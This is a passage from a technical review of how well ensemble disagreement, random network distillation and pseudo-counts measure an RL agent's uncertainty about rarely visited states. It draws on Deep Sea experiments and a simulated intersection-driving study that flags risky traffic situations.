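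$$e_1' = -(0.99\,e_1 + 0.01\rho\, e_2), \qquad e_2' = -(0.99\rho\, e_1 + 0.01\,e_2)$$

The members start with random values of mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between a member's two starting values is also ρ. Every member's target is 0.9 for the common input, where the car has time to cross, and −1 for the rare input, where it crashes.

With ρ = 0, the example is equivalent to a table. The rare input's error decays at a rate of 0.01, which is 1/99 of the common input's rate.

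With ρ = 0.9, training has two phases. First, training on the common input soon removes *e*₁ and also reduces the variance at the rare input from 1 to about 0.19, the value for a state that the agent has never seen but that resembles a familiar one. The rest then decays at a rate of about 0.01(1 − ρ²), or 0.0019. This second phase is slow because each draw of the rare input also disturbs the common one. The following draws of the common input correct the disturbance, which also reverses 81% of the progress at the rare input.

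The table lists the rare input's error and spread (standard deviation) when each draw closes a tenth of the gap for the input drawn.

| Draws of the rare input | Error, ρ = 0 | Spread, ρ = 0 | Error, ρ = 0.9 | Spread, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

After one draw, the similar input has less than half the spread of the dissimilar one but almost twice the error. Training on slower cars has pushed the value of "go" up to about 0.76, although the car would crash. The error is about four times the spread and stays so for the rest of training, because both decay at the same rate. A rare state that resembles common ones can therefore have a small spread even though its prediction is badly wrong. This is most dangerous for edge cases that look ordinary but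 require a different action.

The example also bears on the explanation by sparse updates, which needs each draw of a rare state to have much less effect than in a table. Similarity does weaken each draw, here by a factor of about five. But it also removes most of the spread in advance. After *n* draws, the remaining variance is roughly

$$(1-\rho^2)\,e^{-2\alpha n(1-\rho^2)}$$

For α = 0.1 and the 480 draws estimated earlier for a moment in the speeding-driver encounter, this is at most 0.4% of the starting variance, whatever the similarity. If averaging over a batch of 32 divides each draw's effect by 32, the maximum rises to 12%. In this model, similarity alone cannot keep disagreement high at a state with hundreds of draws, and the small effect of each draw matters more.

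### Random network distillation

Training an ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one. *Random network distillation* measures novelty with less computation. It trains one network, the predictor, to copy the output of a fixed network with random weights on the states that the agent visits. The predictor's error is larger in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, so it serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

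*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared copying error equals the ensemble variance at every input. Training shrinks the copying error by the same rule as an ensemble member's error, and the targets do not affect the variance, so random targets work as well as real ones. The half is needed because the copying error starts as the difference between two independent random networks, which has twice the variance of a single network.

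The result also covers small samples. Half the average squared error of a predictor with *K* outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance measured from *K* + 1 separate networks. This is a scaled chi-squared distribution, so with ten networks the measured variance at a given state has a standard error of 47% of the true value. The measured variances of two equally uncertain states can easily differ by a factor of two, so a ranking of flagged states from ten networks is rough even under ideal conditions.

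Zanger and colleagues checked the equivalence with small networks trained on ten points and tested on 5,000. They compared 512 separate models with one predictor that had 512 outputs, and the discrepancy fell sharply as the networks became wider.

The proof leaves out much of what happens in reinforcement learning. It assumes infinitely wide networks, whose internal features do not change during training. It also assumes infinitely small training steps on the full dataset, while real agents train on random batches. It treats the dataset as fixed, but an agent's data changes with its policy. Under these assumptions, random network distillation shares the ensemble's limitation that the error for a visited state falls to zero after enough training, whether the agent visited it once or a thousand times.

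The equivalence also assumes that the ensemble's targets are fixed. A Q-network's targets include its own estimates for the next state, so its uncertainty about a state also depends on its uncertainty about later states.

### Uncertainty inherited from later states

The *Bellman equation* expresses the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a similar equation for uncertainty. With a discount factor γ, it reads

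$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

*P* is the probability of the next state, and π is the probability that the policy takes action *a*′ there. The *local uncertainty* ν covers only what the agent does not know about the immediate reward and the next state. Under standard assumptions about the prior beliefs, ν is at most a constant divided by the visit count. The sum adds the uncertainty from later states and actions. The discount factor is squared because *u* is a variance.

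O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that, without discounting, *u* is never smaller than the true posterior variance of the Q-value. The proof requires a fixed policy, bounded average rewards, and episodes in which no state occurs twice. The last condition is mild, since one can treat the same state at different times as different states.

The equation adds variances, not standard deviations, which matters for long sequences. Suppose one action leads to a single reward with variance σ², and another to a chain of *H* rewards with variance σ²/*H* each. After *n* trials of each action, the uncertainty about each value is σ²/*n*. An exploration method that gives every step a bonus proportional to its standard deviation adds *H* bonuses of σ/√(*Hn*) for the chain, a total of σ√(*H*/*n*). For *H* = 10, that is about three times the single action's bonus, and the agent has to try the chain ten times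 as often before the two bonuses are equal. In a simulation with such a chain, an agent using these bonuses took much longer to find the better action than one using the uncertainty equation. This supports Osband and colleagues' suspicion that count-based bonuses carry uncertainty inefficiently across time steps.

More visits to a state do not remove the uncertainty that it inherits. Yue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search*, proved this for planning methods that estimate values by sampling possible futures. Suppose the agent samples one action in one state without limit, while the value estimates for the next states stay as they are. The variance of the action's estimated value then approaches

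$$\sum_i p_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(s_i')\big)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of next state *i* and *V̂* is its estimated value. With two equally likely next states, each with a variance of 0.4, the limit is 0.2. The usual sample variance falls to zero instead. It treats the samples as independent, although all samples that pass through the same next state share the error in its estimate. (The uncertainty Bellman equation would give 0.4 without a discount, because it is an upper bound and does not let errors in different next states average out.) The theorem assumes that the planner samples the next states separately from the current one, while many practical planners mix the two.

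In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that visits a state also visits the states that follow it, which limits how much uncertainty the first state inherits from them. Suppose an agent has visited a common state 75,000 times and a speeding driver appeared next in one case out of 5,000, or 15 times in total. If local uncertainty is *C* divided by the visit count, the common state has a local uncertainty of *C*/75,000. It also inherits 1/5,000 of the speeding-driver state's *C*/15, which is another *C*/75,000. The total, 2*C*/75,000, is still 2,500 times smaller than the uncertainty at the speeding-driver state, so it gives little warning of the rare event before it happens.

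Inherited uncertainty can be much larger when the policy differs from the one that collected the data. This can happen in deep Q-learning, because the maximum in the temporal-difference target can select an action the agent has never taken in that state. An agent that is still exploring may soon try the action and correct its value, but one learning from a fixed dataset cannot.

### An untried action further along

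*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a case with a chain of states. The agent's data comes from a policy that always takes action *a*, which leads from each state to the next. The policy being evaluated does the same except in the third state, where it takes action *b*. The data has no example of *b* in that state, so every ensemble member keeps its random starting value for it.

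The agent has data for action *a* in the first two states, but the value of the second state depends on the value of *b* in the third, so the members' estimates also differ for the second state. If the variance for *b* is 1 and each member learns from its own estimates, the variance is γ² in the second state and γ⁴ in the first. With γ = 0.7, as in the tabular illustration by Zanger and colleagues, the variances are 0.49 and 0.24. More visits to the first two states would not change these values.

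A driving agent usually has a discount factor closer to 1, so the uncertainty reaches much further back. With γ = 0.99, 67% of the variance remains 20 steps before the untried action, which is five seconds at four decisions per second. A state may therefore be flagged because of a gap in the data for a situation several seconds later, and an engineer who looks only at the flagged moment might find an ordinary scene.

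Zanger and colleagues propose a way to measure this kind of uncertainty without an ensemble. As in random network distillation, there is a fixed random network *g* and a network *u* that learns to match it. But *u* learns by temporal differences, from an artificial reward:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

This reward makes *g* the correct value function. If the data covers everything the policy will do, *u* must converge to *g*. If the data breaks off, as it does at action *b*, many functions fit it equally well, and *u* generally ends up different from *g*. In the chain, *u* satisfies every learning target exactly but still differs from *g* in the first two states. The squared difference between *u* and *g* is the estimate of uncertainty.

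In the wide limit, half the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-networks that each learn from their own targets. Zanger and colleagues also compared the two in networks of ordinary size, on a chain where the policy takes the untried action with varying probability. An ensemble of 128 networks and a single network with 128 outputs showed similar patterns, with uncertainty highest in the early states, from which the policy was most likely to eventually take the untried action, and low near the end of the chain. The method also helped an agent decide which tasks to decline.

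Ordinary random network distillation measures only local novelty. To spread novelty to earlier states, a second value function can be trained with the copying error as its reward. The standard form of this method failed on the chain because the second value function trains only on experiences in the dataset, none of which contains action *b*, so Zanger and colleagues had to add the local error for each action directly to the output.

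The theory has limits similar to those of the distillation result, and others specific to value estimates. It covers evaluating a fixed policy on fixed data, not an agent that improves its policy as it learns. It also leaves out the slowly updated copy of the network that many agents use to compute their targets. It is still an open question how uncertainty that spreads step by step from local bonuses relates to the variance of an ensemble.

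### Shared and separate targets

Ensemble members pass uncertainty back to earlier states only if each learns from its own estimates. Many algorithms instead give all members the same target, often a pessimistic one such as the mean of their estimates minus the standard deviation. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compared the two designs for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and should avoid actions whose outcomes it cannot predict.

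In the chain, all members with a shared target would learn the same value for the second state and the same value for the first, so the spread would be zero in both states and the members would disagree only about the untried action. Ghasemipour and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their analysis of very wide networks. With shared targets, the variance for the next states in the data stays the same after every round of training, because it reflects only how well the data determines each prediction locally.

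Shared targets are therefore better for finding exactly where data is missing, while separate targets are better for warning that a decision's outcome is uncertain. The two designs can produce quite different flags from the same data, even when the networks and the number of ensemble members are the same.

For pessimistic agents, a shared target has a more serious flaw. Let *d* be the part of a member's prediction that still depends on its random start after one round of training, and let *B* be the matrix that carries values back from later states to earlier ones. The amounts that the two designs subtract from the average value are

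$$\text{separate: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\,d)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]}$$

The separate version carries the differences back first and then measures their spread, so its penalty cannot be negative. The shared version measures the spread first and then multiplies it by *B*, whose entries can be negative because networks extrapolate. If a state's entries are 1 and −1.5 and both local spreads are 1, the shared penalty is −0.5, so the agent raises its value estimate because it is uncertain. With independent differences, the separate penalty would be about 1.8.

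Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random data and linear models. In 221 of them, the shared target produced such a bonus for at least one state. On benchmark tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, agents with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 members. Agents with 64 members and separate targets scored 73 and 71 on the two tasks in the largest maze, compared with 40 and 48 for the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The code for the two designs differed by two lines. These scores measure how well the agents act, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of flags.

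Ghasemipour and colleagues ran a more direct test on a line from −1 to 1, where the policy moves right in steps of 0.1 towards a reward at the far end. They removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33 and trained 64 networks with separate targets. The networks agreed to the right of the gap, from where the policy never enters it. They disagreed to the left, despite plenty of data there, because the policy still had to cross the gap.

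In the same experiment, as the networks became wider under the scaling that the wide-limit theory assumes, the variance became very small and the pattern disappeared. The pattern remained in equally wide networks with a different scaling, which allows them to learn new features from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that feature learning preserves the pattern, but they have no proof. The theory's formulas may therefore understate disagreement in real networks.

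The theory also overestimates the reliability of ensembles made from several outputs of one network, which need less computation than separate networks. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs behave like independent networks, even though they share all layers but the last. In the maze tasks, these ensembles were unreliable and failed with most settings.

Separate targets make it possible to distinguish inherited uncertainty from local uncertainty. If an action leads to one known next state, the local part is the variance at the current state minus γ² times the variance at the next state. In the chain with γ = 0.7, this gives 0.49 − 0.49 × 1 = 0 for the second state, so none of its uncertainty is local. The untried action has no recorded next state, so nothing is subtracted, and its variance of 1 shows where the data is missing.

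## Controlled measurements: uncertainty set against visit counts

In a small simulated environment, researchers can record every visit to every state and compare the counts directly with the agent's uncertainty. Several such experiments use a grid called Deep Sea.

### Deep Sea

Osband and colleagues designed Deep Sea to test exploration. A diver starts in the top left corner of a square grid, for example 30 cells by 30. At each step the diver sinks one row and moves one column left or right. (At the left edge, a move left leads straight down.) A treasure lies in the bottom right corner, and the diver can reach it only by moving right every time. Each move right incurs a small penalty, so an agent that has not found the treasure learns to go left. The action that moves the diver right varies randomly from cell to cell, so the agent cannot reliably reach the treasure by repeating one action.

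The diver can reach only the 465 cells on or below the diagonal of the 30 × 30 grid. Under a random policy, their visit counts differ so much that a single short run contains common, rare and unseen states. In 100 episodes, the diver is in the starting cell 100 times and in the bottom left corner about 14 times, and the chance of reaching the treasure is about one in five million. For 210 of the reachable cells, the expected number of visits is below one.

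Two features of Deep Sea make it easy for uncertainty to follow the visit counts. The standard version is deterministic, so random outcomes cannot keep disagreement high. The agent also receives its position as a grid of zeros with a single one, so the inputs for neighbouring cells are no more alike than those for opposite corners. In traffic, by contrast, a car at 19 metres per second looks almost the same as one at 20. Good results in Deep Sea may therefore not carry over to driving.

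### The spread of one network's values

In *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) ran a random policy for 100 episodes on the 30 × 30 grid while their agent learned from the data. They then plotted the standard deviation of the Q-values in each state against the number of visits to that state.

They obtained this standard deviation from one network instead of an ensemble. Their method places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, draws random weights from it, and measures how much the Q-values vary. In the simplest version, the variance of weight *i* is

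$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{\omega\, n\,(F_i + \varepsilon)}$$

Here *n* is the total number of experiences, and *F<sub>i</sub>* is the average squared gradient of the training loss with respect to the weight. The designer chooses the scale ω. The tiny constant ε keeps the variance finite for weights that no experience has affected.

In a table with one weight per entry, an experience has a non-zero gradient only for its own entry. If gradients are of similar size everywhere, *nF<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the entry's visit count, so the variance is inversely proportional to that count by construction. In a network, many states share each weight, and *nF<sub>i</sub>* measures how much all the experiences together have constrained it. The experiment tests whether the inverse relation between variance and visit count still holds when states share weights.

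The spread was much larger in unvisited cells than in visited ones, and it tended to fall as visits increased. Schmitt and colleagues call this a clear correlation but give no coefficient. They also group the cells into ranges of visit counts, which hides how much the spread varies among cells with similar counts. The plot therefore doesn't show how often a highly uncertain state is actually a frequently visited one.

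The agent had also taken only 3,000 steps, and its replay buffer was large enough to keep every experience. But Hoel and colleagues' claim is about agents at the end of training, after millions of steps, when the buffer has overwritten many early experiences.

The spread is informative only when compared between states, because its absolute size depends on ω. The agent explored well with ω anywhere between 1 and 100, although the standard deviation differs by a factor of ten between these two values.

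That comparison can also fail for technical reasons. When Schmitt and colleagues replaced their network's units with ordinary ReLUs, which output zero for every negative input, exploration became much worse. They suspect that the zero gradients interfere with the uncertainty estimate. If a state's Q-value does not respond to a weight, uncertainty about that weight adds nothing to the spread of that Q-value, however little data the agent has.

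### Ensemble disagreement on the same kind of grid

*Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) makes a similar comparison with an ensemble that combines two kinds of network for predicting the distribution of returns. One kind predicts quantiles, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns. Disagreement is the average distance between the predicted distributions, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other.

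At several points in training, Zanger and colleagues mapped the inverse visit count and the disagreement across the whole grid. They calculated the inverse visit count as 1/(*N* + 0.1) for an action taken *N* times. Each cell showed the higher value of its two actions. The two maps changed similarly, with high values in fewer and fewer cells as the agent explored. They compared the maps by eye and did not measure how closely the values match.

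The formula for the inverse count limits what the maps can reveal about rare states:

| Times the agent has taken the action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse count | 10 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The difference between zero tries and one is ten times as large as the difference between one and infinitely many, so on a linear colour scale such a map mainly separates tried actions from untried ones. Because each cell shows the higher of two values, one untried action also makes a cell look new, even if the diver has passed through it a thousand times. The similarity of the maps is good evidence that disagreement is high for untried actions, but much weaker evidence that it is higher for an action tried twice than for one tried a hundred times.

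Even on this grid, visit counts do not reflect all of the agent's uncertainty. The members of this ensemble learn from a shared target, so their disagreement reflects only local uncertainty, as the theory of shared targets predicts. Zanger and colleagues therefore train a second value function with the disagreement as its reward, so that it adds up the disagreement the agent can expect in later states. This second estimate remained high in the starting cell even after many visits, because the value of starting there depends on the unexplored part of the grid. The visit count therefore tracked the agent's uncertainty about its next learning target, which was low, but not its uncertainty about the total return.

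Exploration became clearly worse when Zanger and colleagues trained the members independently and used their disagreement directly, without the second value function. Disagreement among independently trained members includes some inherited uncertainty, but the result suggests that it was a poorer guide to unexplored cells than an explicit sum of local disagreement.

Predictions from the two kinds of network can also differ permanently. Suppose the return is always 0.25, and the fixed list contains only 0, 0.5 and 1. A quantile network can learn the return exactly, while the fixed-list network has to split its probability evenly between 0 and 0.5. Both predictions then have the correct mean, but the distance between them remains 0.25 no matter how often the state is visited.

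Zanger and colleagues prove an upper limit on this remaining disagreement:

$$\frac{4\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{(1-\gamma)\,K}$$

*R*<sub>max</sub> and *R*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest one-step rewards, and *K* is the number of values each network outputs. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and the paper's setting of *K* = 101, the limit is about 4. The highest possible return in Deep Sea is less than 1, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful there. The remainder may be far smaller than the limit, but it could vary between states for reasons unrelated to visits.

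### Visits or updates?

In both experiments, a state that the agent visits more often also gets more updates. The results therefore fit the sparse-update explanation, but they fit an explanation based on the number of separate visits equally well.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) describes a design that partly separates the two. The agent has a set of extra networks called predictors. Each learns by temporal differences to match its own fixed random network, using an artificial reward like the one in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*. The largest gap between a predictor and its random network is a bonus that draws the agent to uncertain actions. To save computation, the agent updates only one randomly chosen predictor per step.

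With 20 predictors, each one gets a twentieth of the updates, although the agent's experience is the same. Wahab and colleagues point out that less frequent updates make the bonus decay more slowly. The tabular model with α = 0.1 and a fixed target gives an idea of how strong this effect could be:

| Draws of the state, over all predictors | Gap left with 1 predictor | Gap left with 20 predictors |
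|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% |
| 480 | 0% | 8% |

The agent could have visited the state equally often in both cases. If a network shows a similar effect, a state can look uncertain just because training has made little use of its data, as Hoel and colleagues propose.

Wahab and colleagues give this as a reason for a design choice but do not measure it separately. Their tests with different numbers of predictors cannot isolate it, because the bonus is the largest gap. If the gaps start as independent Gaussian values, the largest of 20 is typically about three times as large as a single one, so adding predictors also raises the starting bonus.

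Another experiment by Wahab and colleagues shows that visits and updates are not the only influences on the bonus. They removed all rewards from Deep Sea and counted how many different cells an agent visited in 10,000 episodes. The standard agent found every cell with only one predictor, including all 1,275 on a 50 × 50 grid. A second version trained each predictor to copy its random network directly, without temporal differences. It visited fewer cells even with 20 predictors, though both versions updated one predictor per step. The researchers had expected this, because a directly trained predictor ignores uncertainty about later states and its bonus probably disappears too early. The evidence is indirect, since they report the cells visited and not the bonuses.

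Wahab and colleagues also mention that the bonuses always converged to zero in their experiments. This is consistent with the claim that uncertainty remains high in rare states. Their agent seeks out uncertain states, so a cell doesn't stay rare for long. A driving agent can't do the same with speeding drivers, because it can't make them appear more often.

A direct test of the sparse-update explanation would keep the data fixed and change only how often training uses each part of it. Saxena and Scheinker did this on their map, but they measured Q-value error rather than ensemble disagreement. Repeating their experiment with an ensemble of ten networks would take little compute and test the explanation much more directly than any of the Deep Sea results.

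### An ensemble whose uncertainty did not fall

If disagreement measures a lack of data, it should fall as the agent learns. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) objected in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that there was no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence of this for ensembles. Researchers have since proved some results about ensembles, but under conditions that ordinary deep Q-learning does not meet.

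Charpentier and colleagues added four uncertainty estimates to deep Q-networks and trained the networks on three small control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part arm, and landing a spacecraft. They recorded the uncertainty during training, then replaced the inputs with random noise and checked whether the uncertainty was higher than in normal operation.

| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | During training | Recognising noise |
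|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Switches off random units of one network and compares the outputs | Rose or did not converge | Poor |
| Ensemble | Compares 80 separately trained networks | Rose or did not converge | Poor |
| Deep kernel learning | Compares a state's learned features with 80 reference points | Rose or did not converge | Very good |
| Posterior network | Estimates how much training data lies near the state | Fell | Very good |

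The posterior network works much like a visit counter. It converts the state into a short list of features and estimates the density of the training data around them. It treats this density as a number of observations, *n*, and combines its prediction with a fixed prior that counts as one observation. If *n* is 9, the prediction has a weight of 90% and the prior 10%. If *n* is close to zero, as it should be far from the training data, the prior determines the result and the uncertainty is high.

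One likely reason that an ensemble's disagreement rises during training is that the values grow. The pole-balancing agent earns a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an early episode of 20 steps has a return of 18, and a full episode of 200 steps has a return of 87. If the standard deviation across networks stayed at 5% of the return, the variance would increase more than twentyfold. An ensemble without randomized prior functions also starts with small outputs, and so with little disagreement, which learning can easily increase before the members converge.

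Longer training also does more than add visits to the same states. In the pole-balancing experiment, the replay buffer held only 1,000 experiences, or five full episodes, so the networks may have forgotten older situations while the policy led them into new ones. Charpentier and colleagues tracked how uncertainty changed over time but didn't compare states by visit count, so rare states could still have had more disagreement than common ones at any given moment. The result is a stronger argument against fixed-threshold alarms, because the same level of disagreement can mean different things at different stages of training.

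Ensemble disagreement did contain useful information in these experiments. Agents that followed a randomly chosen member of the ensemble learned faster than agents that chose actions according to the estimated randomness of the returns. An ensemble can apparently guide exploration even if its average disagreement does not fall.

The noise test is more worrying for detecting unseen states. In the pole-balancing task, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every input, so a typical noisy input described a pole leaning by 57 degrees, although an episode ends at 15. Yet disagreement among 80 networks did not reliably separate such states from normal ones.

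Charpentier and colleagues prove that deep kernel learning gives high uncertainty for extreme inputs. As one multiplies a state by larger and larger numbers, its features move away from all the reference points, and the uncertainty returns to its starting value. The posterior network has a similar guarantee. They know of no such guarantee for an ensemble with a limited number of members, since separately trained networks may extrapolate in similar ways. The guarantees apply only in the limit of infinitely large inputs, so they do not establish that the uncertainty is high for a car at 20 metres per second when the agent has trained on cars at up to 12.

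### More data and larger networks

Experiments on image classification allow a cleaner test of whether more data reduces uncertainty, because the researcher controls the dataset and every label is fixed. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They began with 0.5% of the training images and repeatedly added more. They also varied the size of the networks.

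They measured uncertainty by *mutual information*, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities and rises as their predictions diverge. For exact Bayesian inference, they prove that an additional independent example never increases this measure on average, although a particular surprising example can. They also argue that larger networks should have more epistemic uncertainty, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

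The table lists how often the average uncertainty on test images changed in the expected direction from one size to the next. The last two rows are for a modified ensemble that Fellaji and colleagues propose.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble: lower with more data | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Ordinary ensemble: lower with a smaller network | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| Modified ensemble: lower with more data | 100% | 97% | 98% |
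| Modified ensemble: lower with a smaller network | 96% | 98% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the increases in dataset size did not reduce the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty. The measure would behave correctly under exact inference, so Fellaji and colleagues conclude that an ensemble of trained networks approximates exact inference poorly. With very little data, several of the methods they tested had too little uncertainty because the members' predictions were too similar, as in Osband and colleagues' regression example.

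The modified ensemble deliberately makes its ten members differ by having each favour a different class, as if there were one extra example of that class for every 20 real ones. This resembles a randomized prior function, except that the number of artificial examples grows with the real data, so the bias never disappears. Even with unlimited data on an unambiguous image, a perfectly trained member that favours the wrong class would still give that class a probability of about 5%. Disagreement between the members therefore never falls to zero, although the ensemble's uncertainty does decrease as data accumulates.

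Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that uncertainty collapses in larger networks because each one contains many partly independent subnetworks and behaves like their average. If each member of an ensemble is itself the average of 25 independent networks, the variance between members falls to one twenty-fifth of what it would be with single networks, without any new data. Kirsch observed the collapse in simple networks and in large image models, and recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large models into diverse parts.

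Only part of this carries over to reinforcement learning. The results mainly concern classification, where the outputs are probabilities and the labels do not change. A Q-network predicts unbounded values and learns from its own changing estimates. Fellaji and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for regression, which includes learning Q-values. They also enlarged the whole dataset, which is different from adding visits to one state.

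The warning about network size has a parallel in reinforcement learning. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiment with a gap in the data, wider networks disagreed less under one scaling of the weights. An engineer who replaces a driving agent's networks with larger ones should therefore not reuse the old threshold for raising an alarm. If disagreement shrinks by the same factor in every state, the states keep the same ranking and a search for the most uncertain ones still works. None of these experiments tested whether disagreement shrinks that evenly.

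### Counting when no state repeats

On a grid, a second visit to a state is easy to identify. At the intersection, speeds and positions are continuous, so the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Nearly every state in the training data has a count of one, and all states outside the data have a count of zero.

Dividing each variable into ranges solves this only for small problems. With four other cars, the intersection scene has ten variables: the agent's speed and distance, and the position and speed of each other car. Ten ranges per variable give ten billion cells, and three million training steps can reach at most 0.03% of them. Wider ranges give higher counts, but they may put a speeding driver in the same cell as an ordinary one.

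Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a *pseudo-count* from a model that estimates how probable each state is. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to a state, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on that state once more. If the model simply recorded frequencies, with *N* visits in *n* steps, ρ would be *N*/*n* and ρ′ would be (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Solving for *N* gives

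$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A state whose probability rises from 0.00010 to 0.00015 has a pseudo-count of about 2, while one whose probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101 has a pseudo-count of about 99. A good model also raises the probability of similar states, so a scene can have a pseudo-count of 50 even if it has never occurred in exactly that form. The pseudo-count therefore depends on which states the model treats as similar.

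Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the probability model. Each time the agent visits a state, their method flips a set of coins and records every result as +1 or −1. A network then learns to predict these results from the state. Because the flips are random, the best it can do for a given state is to predict their average. For *n* visits, the expected square of this average is

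$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\right)^{2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

where *c<sub>j</sub>* is the result of one coin on visit *j*. After one visit the square is exactly 1, after four visits it is 0.25 on average, and after a hundred it is 0.01. Averaging over many coins makes the estimate more precise. With 20 coins, the typical error for a state with many visits is still about 32%. In their tests, Lobel and colleagues recovered the true visit counts more accurately than earlier methods did.

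Random network distillation uses a fixed target for each state, while the coin-flip method draws a new random target at every visit, so even a fully trained coin-flip network retains information about the number of visits. Training on the same stored visit 64 times adds no new flips and should leave the estimated count unchanged. An engineer could use this count to investigate why an ensemble disagrees about a state. If both the count and the disagreement are high, too few effective updates, noise or uncertainty about later states are more likely causes than a lack of visits.

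*Count Counts* (2025) applies the coin-flip method to language models trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. The state is the text so far, and long chains of reasoning almost never repeat word for word. A small coin-flip network estimates how familiar a line of reasoning is, and the model receives an extra reward for unfamiliar ones. Training with this bonus produced more varied reasoning and better results on difficult benchmarks than training without it. The pseudo-count was used to guide exploration, and the benchmark results do not establish that it would also identify the answers most likely to be wrong.

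## Driving studies: flagging rare traffic situations

The three claims about rare states come from a driving simulator, where Hoel and colleagues measured how much their networks disagreed but not how often the agent had visited each state. Their evidence came mainly from collisions. Disagreement rose before collisions, which became rarer when the agent acted more carefully at times of high disagreement.

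### The simulated intersection

In each episode, the agent's car approaches an intersection at 10 metres per second from 50 to 60 metres away, while one to four other cars approach on the crossing road. A quarter of the other cars stop at the intersection and the rest drive through, whatever the agent does. The agent can't tell in advance which cars will stop. A car that reaches the end of its road starts again at the other end. The goal is 10 metres past the last crossing point, and an episode lasts at most 20 seconds.

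The agent has six actions. "Take way" makes the car drive as if the road were empty, "give way" makes it stop before the intersection, and each of the other four makes it let one particular car pass first. A controller turns the action into gradual acceleration or braking of at most 5 m/s². The agent receives a reward for crossing, a penalty for crashing, and a small penalty for jerky driving.

Ten networks with randomized prior functions estimate the Q-values. In each training episode, one randomly chosen network drives. After training, the agent uses the average of all ten, but it considers only actions on which the networks roughly agree. The measure of disagreement is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean:

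$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}_k\,[Q_k(s,a)]}{\mathrm{mean}_k\,[Q_k(s,a)]}$$

If the Q-values for "take way" have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the coefficient is 0.05.

To choose a threshold, Hoel and colleagues tested the agent on the same 100 episodes of ordinary driving every 50,000 training steps. After about a million steps, the average coefficient of the chosen actions settled at around 0.04, and 99% of the values were below 0.15. They set the threshold at 0.2, so that the agent would accept nearly all of its usual decisions. The actions it did not choose often had higher coefficients, which makes sense because a trained agent seldom tries them.

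If every action exceeds the threshold, the agent uses a *fallback action*, a version of "give way" that can brake at up to 10 m/s² and does not have to brake gradually.

### Collisions with and without the threshold

The ensemble learned faster than a single deep Q-network and crashed less, but it still had occasional collisions in the test episodes after training. In one of them, the agent braked too late to avoid a car in the intersection. The coefficient of variation rose sharply while the agent was making the wrong decisions. With the threshold in place, the agent braked in time, and all the other collisions disappeared too.

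Zero collisions in 100 episodes is a good result, but a sample that small is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Hoel and colleagues also chose the threshold using the test episodes, so the result doesn't show how well that threshold would work on new episodes.

They then tested the agent on faster traffic. They gave all other cars the same target speed and varied it from 10 to 20 metres per second, although no car in training had a target above 12. Without the threshold, collisions became more common as speeds rose, but with it the agent avoided most of them and used the fallback in more and more episodes. In one case with a car at 20 metres per second, the networks predicted that the agent would get across first, but the coefficient exceeded 0.2 for every action just before the last point at which the agent could stop.

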